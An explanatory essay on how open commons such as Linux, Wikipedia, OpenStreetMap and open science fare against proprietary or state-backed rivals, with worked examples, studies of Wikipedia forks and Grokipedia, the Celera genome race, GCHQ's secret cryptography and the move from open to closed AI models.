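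Contributors can protect themselves better before a dispute starts than after. Nobody can put Linux under a closed licence, because thousands of people and companies hold the copyright to parts of it. Foster recommends projects that belong to a neutral foundation and have maintainers from several companies. A good licence alone isn't enough, because an owner can restrict access without changing it. Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, kept the licence but made the tool's development and releases private, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox.

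### Linux against Windows

A fork starts with the same code as its rival, but Linux has had to compete with products that share none of its code and, on desktops, had nearly all the users. Its success has varied widely by market. Every machine on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers has run Linux since November 2017, and Linux and its close relatives run roughly nine in ten web servers. On desktop and laptop computers, however, Linux accounted for about 4% of the web visits that the traffic counter StatCounter recorded in 2025, while Windows accounted for about 70%.

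Linux's supporters long expected it to overtake Windows everywhere, because so many users help to improve it. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) tests this expectation with a model that gives Linux two generous advantages: it is free, and it improves more than Windows does with each additional user.

In the model, new users arrive all the time, and each either buys Windows or downloads Linux. Each system becomes more attractive as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write programs for popular systems. The influence of past users fades with time. Windows starts with more users and is the better product. Microsoft sets its price with future profits in mind, while nobody plans on behalf of Linux.

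Suppose that the extra amounts new users would pay to have Windows instead of Linux are spread evenly from zero to *b*. At a price of *p*, the fraction who buy Windows is 1 − *p*/*b*. Let *b* be $100, and suppose that 100 new users arrive each year and that one new Linux user helps Linux as much as four new Windows users help Windows. The table leaves out the fading influence of past users.

| Price of Windows | Windows buyers | Linux users | Microsoft's revenue | Change in Windows' advantage |
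|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 | 50 | $2,500 | 50 − 4 × 50 = −150 |
| $20 | 80 | 20 | $1,600 | 80 − 4 × 20 = 0 |
| $10 | 90 | 10 | $900 | 90 − 4 × 10 = +50 |

If Microsoft cared only about this year's revenue, it would charge $50 for Windows, and Linux would soon overtake it. Because Microsoft looks ahead, it charges about $20, giving up $900 this year to keep its advantage. If Linux improved faster, Microsoft could cut the price further. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat show that Windows can stay ahead no matter how much more Linux gains from each user. A commons with no one to set a strategy can lose to a rival that improves more slowly but has a head start and plans ahead.

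Other assumptions in the model would reverse this result. Suppose that 25 of the 100 new users insist on Linux at any price. Even if Microsoft gave Windows away, it would get at most 75, and its advantage would shrink by 25 a year (75 − 4 × 25 = −25). Windows also loses if past users' influence fades so fast that Microsoft could not keep it ahead even by giving it to everybody. If Linux is at least as good as Windows at the start, nobody in the model pays for Windows. A fixed yearly development cost makes Microsoft more likely to leave the market eventually.

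Piracy, by contrast, helps Windows compete with Linux. People who copy Windows illegally pay nothing, but they still add to its users, and some of them would otherwise have chosen Linux.

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat tested two of these predictions against server sales in 2001. Across 45 countries, Linux sold less relative to Windows where piracy was more common, though a link that strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time. In a smaller set of 22 countries, Linux did better where government bodies promoted open source. Linux's popularity could be the cause of that promotion rather than the result, since governments may promote what their programmers already like.

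The model fits desktops well. People choose a computer for the programs it runs, most of those programs were written for Windows, and the machine usually comes with Windows installed.

The model's assumptions don't hold for servers and supercomputers. Windows never had the same head start there, because many of these machines ran Unix, an older family of systems. Linux is similar enough to Unix that programs were fairly easy to move. Many of the buyers employ programmers who can repair and adapt the system themselves, and an owner of ten thousand servers saves ten thousand licence fees by using Linux. Linux also had companies such as IBM to plan for it, and they spent heavily on it for their own reasons. These companies were much like the model's 25 users who insist on Linux, except that they also wrote code.

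Android's success suggests that ordinary consumers were never the obstacle to Linux's adoption. Google built Android on Linux and let manufacturers install it for free, and it now runs most of the world's smartphones. Few people chose Linux for their phones or Windows for their desktop computers.

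## Wikipedia against its copies and competitors

Wikipedia should be easier to overtake than Linux. Its copyleft licence lets anyone copy every article, even for profit, as long as they credit the writers. An encyclopedia also has no hidden workings, so anyone who can read an article can take over maintaining it. The copy that came closest to replacing the original was of the Spanish edition, and it appeared in 2002, when that edition was nine months old.

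### The Spanish editors leave

At that time Wikipedia belonged to Bomis, an internet company run by Jimmy Wales, and Bomis paid Larry Sanger to lead the project. The Spanish edition had 20 to 25 people who worked on it every day and about 30 who came once or twice a week. Edgar Enyedy, one of the most active, described what went wrong in an interview with the media scholar Nathaniel Tkacz, published as *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011).

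The Spanish editors felt that Wales and Sanger saw them as translators of the English edition. They had to use out-of-date software, and Bomis refused them access to the server. Then Sanger mentioned in passing that Bomis might start selling advertisements on Wikipedia within months. Enyedy asked for a public promise that there would be none, and when it didn't come, he and the other regulars left.

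The editors had every right to take the articles, but doing so was hard. Wikipedia's downloadable database was out of date, and the instructions for the software were barely readable. Enyedy needed a week to get a server running. The editors then copied the articles by hand, one at a time, to Enciclopedia Libre, their new site, which the University of Seville hosted for free.

The Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year, but two years after the split it was larger than Enciclopedia Libre. By January 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles, while Enciclopedia Libre had about 45,000. The Spanish Wikipedia now has 2.15 million, and Enciclopedia Libre had shut down by late 2024.

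Wikipedia recovered partly by giving the rebels much of what they wanted. Wales promised not to run advertisements, the site moved from .com to .org, and a non-profit foundation took it over. Enyedy believes the fork forced these changes. He also says it was never meant to last ("It was merely a form of pressure"), though he has a reason to say so because the fork lost. Wales and Sanger still disagreed about the advertising when the interview appeared, according to *From the archives* (2019), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. But the threat that other language editions might follow would have given Wales a good reason to act quickly.

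The outcome is still puzzling because in software, the side with most of the active maintainers usually wins, and Enciclopedia Libre had nearly all of them. Enyedy's explanation is that contributors come and go, and "newcomers reached Wikipedia first".

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of the editors on each site leave every year. The fork starts with 50 editors and attracts 5 new ones a year, while Wikipedia starts with none and attracts 30.

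| | Fork's editors | Wikipedia's editors |
|---|---|---|
| At the split | 50 | 0 |
| After 1 year | 40 | 30 |
| After 2 years | 33 | 51 |
| After 5 years | 22 | 83 |
| In the long run | 17 | 100 |

The long-run number of editors is the yearly intake divided by the fraction who leave each year, so it does not depend on how many there were at the start. Newcomers can decide a contest between encyclopedias because they are useful almost at once. Someone who knows the history of Zaragoza can improve the article about it within an hour, whereas a new kernel developer may need months to learn the code.

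### Why people came to Wikipedia

Before Wikipedia, Wales and Sanger started Nupedia, an online encyclopedia that also relied on volunteers. It asked its writers for a CV and put each article through seven steps of review. After a year it had just over 20 articles, according to the feature *Wikipedia may be the largest compendium of human knowledge ever created*. Wales and Sanger then proposed a wiki, a site whose pages many people can edit. Nupedia's expert volunteers weren't keen, so the two launched Wikipedia as a separate site.

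Benjamin Mako Hill, a researcher and Wikipedia contributor, studied why Wikipedia had succeeded where seven earlier English-language projects had not. The seven included Nupedia, Interpedia (begun in 1993), Everything2 and h2g2. *Why Wikipedia survives while others haven't* (Skomorokh, 2011) listed the last two as still running. Hill's written study drew on 11 interviews and some 3,000 pages of archives, according to Copyright Evidence's *Hill (2013)*.

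*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2011) offers four explanations for Wikipedia's success over its competitors. Wikipedia set out to make something familiar, so newcomers knew what an article should look like. Its founders focused on articles, while some competitors focused on technology. Contributing took little effort. Nobody owned an article, so a stranger could correct one without asking its author.

Nieman Lab, reporting on Hill's talk, said that the first explanation seems obvious only in retrospect. The same worry applies to all four explanations, because with one success and seven failures, almost anything unique to Wikipedia can look like the cause.

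Two later rivals changed some of these features. Sanger, who had left Wikipedia in 2002, launched Citizendium publicly in 2007. Contributors had to use their real names, and experts could settle disputes and approve finished articles. Citizendium began with a copy of Wikipedia but soon dropped the articles its members had not changed, hoping members would prefer to write their own. After five years it had about 16,000 articles, while the English Wikipedia had more than 3.5 million. Experts had approved roughly 150 of Citizendium's articles.

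Google's Knol, which opened in 2008, gave each article a named author, who could earn a share of the advertising income and decided whether others could edit the article. Several authors could write competing articles on the same subject. Knol had 100,000 articles within about six months, so money and Google's name attracted writers. But readers who found a mistake often had to persuade the author to fix it, and they might have to choose among several articles to find a good one. Google closed Knol in 2012.

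Both failures fit Hill's account, since Citizendium made contributing harder and Knol brought back ownership. They also fit the simpler explanation that Wikipedia already had the readers by 2007, so even a rival with perfect rules might have struggled to find contributors.

### When a government blocks the original

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia on the mainland. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, opened its own encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, six months later. Registered users write the entries, and Baidu checks them and follows the government's censorship rules. In 2007 the chair of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, accused Baidu of copying from Wikipedia without respecting its licence. Baidu Baike has since claimed more than 25 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia has about 1.5 million. Most mainland readers never had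 a free choice between the two, so Baidu's success is poor evidence that its encyclopedia would have beaten Wikipedia in open competition.

During the block, editors in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore could still use the Chinese Wikipedia, but they had suddenly lost many of their colleagues and readers. Economists often expect people in a smaller group to contribute more, because they can rely less on others. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found that these editors' contributions instead fell by 42.8% on average after the block.

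Zhang and Zhu think people enjoy contributing more when more people benefit or take part. The editors who seemed to care most about the social side of Wikipedia cut back the most, which supports this view. Some of the fall could instead have happened because editors had less to correct or answer when fewer others were writing.

Whatever the cause, a commons that loses contributors can also lose much of the work of those who remain. Suppose 100 editors each make 10 edits a month, and a block removes 60 of the editors. At the same pace, the other 40 would still make 400 edits a month. If they respond as the Chinese editors did, they make only 229.

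Russia's Ruwiki is a copy of Wikipedia that the government favours. Vladimir Medeyko, who had long headed the Russian association of Wikipedia supporters, launched it in 2023 with about 1.9 million articles copied from the Russian Wikipedia. Its editors changed articles to comply with Russian law, for example on the war in Ukraine. Researchers who compared the two encyclopedias found that Ruwiki had altered only a small fraction of the articles. On most subjects it therefore offered nothing new, and readers had little reason to switch while they could still reach the original. They would lose that choice if Russia blocked Wikipedia, as China did.

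### An encyclopedia that an AI maintains

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too left-wing. Its language model, Grok, copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, added material from elsewhere on the internet and rewrote the result, as Adair (2026) explains in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. Readers can suggest changes but cannot edit the articles themselves.

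*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia's launch and found much of the newer encyclopedia highly derivative of Wikipedia, including articles that carried no notice of Wikipedia's licence. Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from the originals.

Grokipedia grew from about 885,000 articles at launch to more than six million by August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克的 AI 百科 Grokipedia 已三个多月无更新* (杨, 2026). The English Wikipedia took about nineteen years to reach six million.

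Grokipedia's use is harder to measure. Masnick and Moody, on the website Techdirt, quote a passage saying that Grokipedia's own counters showed over 4.7 million views each for its pages on the Beatles and Alexander the Great, but such counters may include visits by software. AI systems still cite Wikipedia far more often. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing company Ahrefs counted 24.9 million AI citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to one.

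Grokipedia's sources also seem weaker. According to figures DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, nearly 22% of its articles rely on blacklisted sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors drew up the blacklist, which gives Wikipedia an advantage, but *What did Elon change?* found the same pattern using outside scholars' ratings. In September 2026 the *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) team checked 200 articles on core subjects. Grokipedia cited fewer sources per 1,000 words than Wikipedia, and academic work made up a smaller share of its citations in 88% of the article pairs.

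Citations are only a rough guide to accuracy. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked the articles about himself on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600. A second Grokipedia article credited him with the career of a baseball player with the same name. This is a tiny sample, but few people could have checked it better. Adair also found that Grokipedia supplied details and context that Wikipedia lacked, and he suggests that Wikipedia's editors use AI to look for such material.

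Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, noticed that it had not added SpaceX's stock market listing of 12 June, although several users had suggested it. They examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found none that xAI's system had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. Two automated accounts had made 57.8% of all edit requests, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*, and both had stopped submitting them by mid-April. Updates resumed only in late September.

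The interruption is weak evidence about what AI can do, since a company that cared more could presumably have kept the system running. It is better evidence of the risk of relying on one owner. A single decision or fault at xAI left six million articles to go out of date for five months, whereas thousands of Wikipedia's editors can lose interest in the same week and the rest can keep editing.

### How volunteers respond to a strong rival

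A rival can harm a commons without producing anything better, if it reaches potential contributors first. The best evidence comes from OpenStreetMap, a world map begun in 2004 that volunteers draw and anyone may use. Google Maps reached different countries at different times, so *The Divergent Effect of Competition on Platforms* (Nagaraj and Piezunka, 2024) could compare places where it had arrived with places where it had not.

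Their data cover 87 countries from 2004 to 2015. People who were already contributing to OpenStreetMap each contributed about 2% more after Google arrived. The increase was larger in countries where open-source software was popular, which suggests some of them were defending a cause. But contributions from new recruits fell by roughly 40%, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Does Competition Hurt or Help in Motivating Volunteers?* reports that the total fell too. Nagaraj and Piezunka think people who already had a good map were less likely to discover OpenStreetMap.

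The 40% may be too high. New recruits' contributions were already drifting down in the quarters before Google arrived, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But the effect disappeared when Nagaraj and Piezunka assigned the arrival dates to countries at random, as it should if the real dates mattered.

Loyal veterans can hide a loss of newcomers for a while. In the calculation about the Spanish split, 30% of editors left each year, and an extra 2% from those who stayed could not make up for a much smaller intake. OpenStreetMap lost most of the public to Google but has survived, partly because Google's competitors, such as Uber, Grab and Apple, use its data in their own products.

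### Readers who never arrive

AI chatbots and search engines now answer many questions using what Wikipedia's volunteers wrote, so the person asking need not visit Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia*, Gildersleve (2025) sees these tools as a greater challenge than Grokipedia because they take both the content and the audience.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, having improved its methods for filtering out automated visits, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers, search engines that display information directly, and young people's preference for video. Meanwhile, automated downloads had increased the bandwidth used for images and videos by half since January 2024.

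The foundation earns some money from companies that use Wikipedia on a large scale by selling them fast, reliable access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had also signed up. They pay for delivery, since the articles are free. The money helps with servers and staff, but Wikipedia doesn't pay its editors, so it can't simply hire replacements for the readers who would have become editors.

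Wikipedia has survived a shortage of new editors before. Between 2007 and 2013, the number of people who made at least five edits a month to the English edition fell from about 51,000 to 31,000. Researchers attribute much of this decline to experienced editors and their automated tools, which rejected a growing share of newcomers' edits. The number of articles still doubled, no rival overtook Wikipedia, and the number of editors later recovered to around 40,000.

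Wikipedia still had plenty of readers during that decline, so it could recover by treating newcomers better. A loss of readers is harder to reverse, and its effects appear slowly. If the intake in the earlier calculation halves from 30 to 15 a year, an encyclopedia with 100 editors still has 85 after one year and 75 after two, but the number eventually falls to 50. If every reader were equally likely to join, an 8% fall in readers would mean only 8 fewer editors in the long run. The real loss could be smaller, because people who only want to look up a fact, such as the height of a mountain, were never very likely to become editors.

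Early signs suggest that editing does suffer. Liang Lyu and colleagues found that after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, new and popular Wikipedia articles that resembled what it could produce lost more views and edits than those that did not. That model had no information about recent events. Today's systems can search the web, so what they produce now overlaps with much more of Wikipedia.

Even if fewer new editors join, Wikipedia can probably keep its lead in content for years on subjects that hardly change. An article about Alexander the Great stays useful with little attention, but one about a serving minister can be wrong within hours. Small language editions are even more vulnerable to a shortage of editors, because a handful of people may do most of the work. AI companies that rely on Wikipedia have their own reasons to prevent such a shortage. Besides paying for access, they could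 show their users where an answer came from and how to correct it.

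## Open science against secret and private research

Scientists sign everything they publish, and their jobs depend on it, whereas few Wikipedia readers know who wrote the article they are reading. Published science is also an open-access commons, so companies and intelligence agencies can read all of it while keeping their own research to themselves. Some have done so for decades.

### Paid in credit

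Credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, and scientists usually prove they were first by publishing. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about this rule of priority from 1957 on. Stephan and Levin (1996) credit Merton, among others, with seeing that the rule encourages scientists to share their findings quickly.

David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explains why it makes sense to pay researchers for being the first to publish a finding. An employer can see whether researchers turn up at the laboratory, but not how well they think, so it has to reward results. Unlike a second ton of coal, a second paper with the same finding is worth very little, so the reward goes to the first. Researchers must also publish their method so that other scientists can check the work. A basic salary, often for teaching, protects them against years of bad luck.

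A free rider can copy a published idea but not the credit for it, and the author gains if the copier cites the paper. In Stein's model of the two bakeries, Ann shared an idea only because Ben might share one in return, but a scientist is rewarded for publishing even if most readers never share anything in return.

This works only while the credit is worth more than the secret. Suppose that publishing a discovery is worth $100,000 to a chemist over a career, and that keeping it secret brings in $30,000 a year until somebody else publishes it. If others need two years to find it, the secret is worth $60,000 and the chemist gains more by publishing. If they need five, it is worth $150,000 and the chemist gains more by keeping it secret. So the leak delay affects both how much people contribute and how long their secrets last.

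In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) use this difference in rewards to separate science from technology. Scientists work to increase public knowledge, while technologists work for the income from owning a discovery. Scientists who give their findings away cannot earn a living by selling them, so Dasgupta and David conclude that science needs public subsidies. Companies that employ scientists have to deal with both motives. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) model the resulting conflict between researchers who want to publish and employers who may lose out if they do.

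Priority rewards findings more than data, so scientists have a reason to withhold data until they have published every paper they can from it. David lists this withholding and poor documentation among the faults of open science. The people who ran the public genome project had to find another way to make laboratories share data.

### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of it. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Anybody could use the data without making the promises that the HapMap licence later required. Scientists get hardly any credit for posting raw sequences, but laboratories that broke the rule could expect trouble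 with their next grant.

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. Celera could download the public project's data as it appeared, and the draft genome it published in February 2001 combined that data with its own. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera could not have assembled its draft without their work. Celera's scientists disagreed, and later published a version built from the company's own data. Whether or not Celera needed the public data, it was in the ideal position for a free rider, because it could use all of that data as well as its own.

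Williams (2010) found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that only 1,682 of 27,882 known genes, about 6%, were in Celera's draft but not yet in the public data. Academics could look them up for free if they agreed not to pass the data on or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to Celera's data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it needed a further licence. The customers knew that the public project would reach the same genes by 2003, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it."

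The delay model predicts that the defector leads when there is almost no copying delay. Celera did lead, but only for two years. The public project sequenced 1,047 of the missing genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. In the model, the defector keeps finding new secrets to replace those that leak. Celera ran out of new secrets because it stopped sequencing in 2001 and the human genome is finite.

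The public project could also keep going because it didn't depend on customers. Celera's arrival seems to have sped it up. Within months, the public project's leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a draft before then.

Williams then asked whether Celera's restrictions had affected later research. Genes that Celera had held appeared in an average of 1.2 papers on their links to traits and diseases between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others were used in a diagnostic test. But the public project had first targeted genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera may have been left with less interesting ones.

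To deal with this, Williams compared each gene before and after it entered the public data. While Celera's restrictions applied, a gene had 0.11 fewer papers a year and was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to any trait, counting tentative links. A third comparison used only Celera's genes and compared those made public in 2002 with those made public in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The later group soon attracted as many new papers each year as the earlier one, but it stayed behind in known links for years. The results are consistent with an extra year of restrictions causing the loss of a year of research that nobody ever made up.

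Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. One likely reason is that licences were hard to negotiate. A company that develops a test before asking for a licence has already spent its money, so the owner can demand a high price. Researchers may also have worried about the patents Celera was applying for.

In the delay model, each secret is one idea missing from the commons, but the commons also loses whatever people would have built on that idea. Celera's own customers lost that later work too. The commons may still have gained from the race with Celera. If each gene attracts about the same amount of research, losing 30% of the research on 6% of genes means losing less than 2% of the total. Getting the rest of the genome even a few months sooner could have been worth more than that, and Williams is careful not to claim that the world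 would have been better off without Celera.

### When scientists shut each other out

The genomics company Celera restricted access to a few genes, but during the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries (including Britain, France, Italy and later the United States) and the Central Powers (including Germany and Austria-Hungary) lost access to most of what the other side published. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, publicly defended Germany's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists responded with a boycott that shut colleagues from the Central Powers out of international associations and most conferences. It did not officially end until June 1926. Germany sent no mathematicians to the international congresses of mathematicians in 1920 and 1924, but sent 106 in 1928.

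Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured one part of the copying delay directly in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using the stamps Harvard librarians put on journals when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, 500 days in 1917 and still 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27.

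The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from their own country. Citations of the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in this way, so most scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research with scientists who had relied on their own country's. American biochemists had depended heavily on German research, and American biologists hardly at all. After 1914 the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who depended even more on the enemy camp, published 55% fewer than they would have if all the leading research they used had come from home. Both groups were on the side that organised the boycott, so exclusion also hurt the side that imposed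 it.

These estimates cover the war and the boycott together, and scientists had other reasons to publish less in wartime. The results hold when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they account for how badly each country suffered. The pattern also appears within the United States, where there was no fighting. So lost access probably explains much of the decline, though nobody can say how much the boycott alone caused.

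In the delay model, a camp can increase its lead by cutting off its rival and still be worse off. Suppose one camp produces 60 ideas a year and the other 40. If news takes a month to travel between them, the larger camp lacks about 3 of the other's ideas and leads by fewer than 2. If news takes 18 months, the larger camp leads by 30 ideas but lacks 60 of the other's. The real losses may be greater, because scientists who lack access to others' ideas also produce fewer of their own. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of research hurt about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%.

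A commons loses little by expelling a free rider, who wasn't sharing anything. German scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden were in the best position because they kept citing foreign research as before.

### What the codebreakers kept to themselves

Secrecy is particularly valuable in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Most scientists' work becomes valuable by spreading, but James Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptographers get the most from theirs by telling possible opponents as little as they can. They publish instead inside closed communities, like the one Ellis belonged to at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

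Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key first. Ellis proved in 1970 that this was unnecessary in theory. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another, which unlocks it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes only the product. Unlocking a message requires the primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper listens.

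The academics who rediscovered these methods knew nothing of this work, and GCHQ revealed it only in December 1997. The table also includes differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that IBM discovered while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Leak delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | Mid-1976 | Over 6 years |
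| A practical method using two primes (now called RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public (now called Diffie-Hellman) | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine mixes the secret key into both, but the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, just as adding the same unknown number to 7 and 4 leaves them 3 apart. Some differences are more likely than others to survive the rest of the process, and the attacker can use these to work out the key.

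IBM's designers chose the lookup tables in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The government published the tables but not the reasons for them. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, recalls that IBM kept the reasons secret after talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), because they would have revealed the attack. Some outsiders suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor. Others worked out several of the design rules without discovering the attack, so publishing a product does not always reveal the knowledge behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice to IBM's in December 2026. They announced that their AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the methods.

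In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir made public an attack that took a few minutes on a personal computer to break a version of DES with half the usual number of steps. The full version was much harder to break, and even an improved attack needed more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

As far as anyone knows, the academics found all of these secrets themselves, without a leak. How soon that happens depends on how many people are looking. If each open researcher has a 1% chance of rediscovering a particular secret in a year, ten researchers need about ten years on average and 200 need about six months. The leak delay therefore shrinks as the commons grows, whereas the delay model assumed it was independent of the commons' size. More contributors uncover the defector's secrets sooner, in addition to producing more ideas of their own.

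Very few people worked on cryptography at first. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the field in the United States as largely the NSA's domain until the 1970s. After 1976 it grew into an ordinary academic subject, with its own conferences and journals, and academics began to discover things that GCHQ had not. One was a family of public-key methods based on the knapsack problem, the problem of finding which of many numbers add up to a given total, although these methods turned out to be weak.

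The academics also saw better what public keys were for. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to write to strangers, but businesses and private citizens do so all the time. GCHQ's researchers also didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. GCHQ had the idea of public keys early, and intelligence agencies could read every open paper on the day it came out, but according to Schneier, the first military device with public-key cryptography appeared only in the 1980s, after the academic work.

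In 1997 the US government held an open competition to find a successor to DES. Cryptographers around the world attacked each other's designs for more than two years, and a cipher by two Belgian researchers won in 2000. The government approved it for top-secret documents in 2003, so it had evidently come to trust the open community's work. The NSA may still have had secrets of its own. The table can include only secrets that somebody later disclosed, and the ones that academics never found would have the longest delays.

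### Proteins, from a public archive to private models

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have collected the results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Leading journals won't publish a new structure unless its discoverers deposit it there, so anyone who wants the credit has to share the data.

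DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its program AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these protein structures. Replacing them would have cost about $17 billion, at the commonly quoted figure of $100,000 each. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2 won an international contest in predicting protein shapes by a wide margin, and its predictions were often nearly as accurate as experiments.

At first DeepMind described only the outline of its method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used the hints to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2 as a leading laboratory's breakthrough that a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. GCHQ's secrets had lasted years, partly because nobody outside knew there was anything to find. Paul David points out that knowing something can be done is an important step towards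 discovering how. A company that publicises its results gives competitors that knowledge even if it keeps its methods secret.

In July 2021 the two groups published their methods on the same day, and DeepMind also released AlphaFold 2's code and trained parameters. It allowed commercial use of the parameters from January 2022, and by that summer it had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind did not release the training code. OpenFold, a group of academics and companies, wrote its own and published its own trained version in June 2022.

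DeepMind drew heavily on open science and contributed a great deal in return. Credit can motivate a company too. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. The new program could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, which made it much more valuable to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery. *Nature* published the paper without the code. Outsiders could use only a website that limited daily predictions and did not accept most drug-like molecules. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November DeepMind released the code, but gave the parameters only to academics who asked for them and agreed not to use them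 commercially.

By then, others had rebuilt the program from the published description. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September. In November, six months after the announcement, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and free for any use. Some of that time was unavoidable, because a team that knows exactly what to do must still train its own model. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long training might take for a large language model.

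The newest models may be harder to reproduce. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described a private successor to AlphaFold 3 that was more than twice as accurate on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. It published the results but hardly explained the method. Chai Discovery had already kept its next model, Chai-2, private. As in Balletta and Tesoriere's model, sharing became less attractive to firms as their work got closer to something they could sell.

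Private data could make the delay longer. Drug companies have thousands of structures of proteins bound to possible drugs that they never deposited in the public archive. Several of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, have been training a version of OpenFold's latest model on these structures without showing them to each other. They share the result only among members, though it builds on an open project. If the extra data helps a great deal, members could stay ahead of the open models for years. Outsiders can work out a method for themselves, but to match the data they would have to pay to repeat most of the experiments.

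## Open AI models and the closed frontier

Like AlphaFold, large language models went from published method to private product, but they did so sooner. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could build on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and main sources of training data, but the company sold access to the model instead of releasing it. As late as March 2022, DeepMind published a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, one of the two big gains in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues later identified.

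A year later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, data, training method and compute, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much. According to The Washington Post, Google told its researchers in early 2023 to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products.

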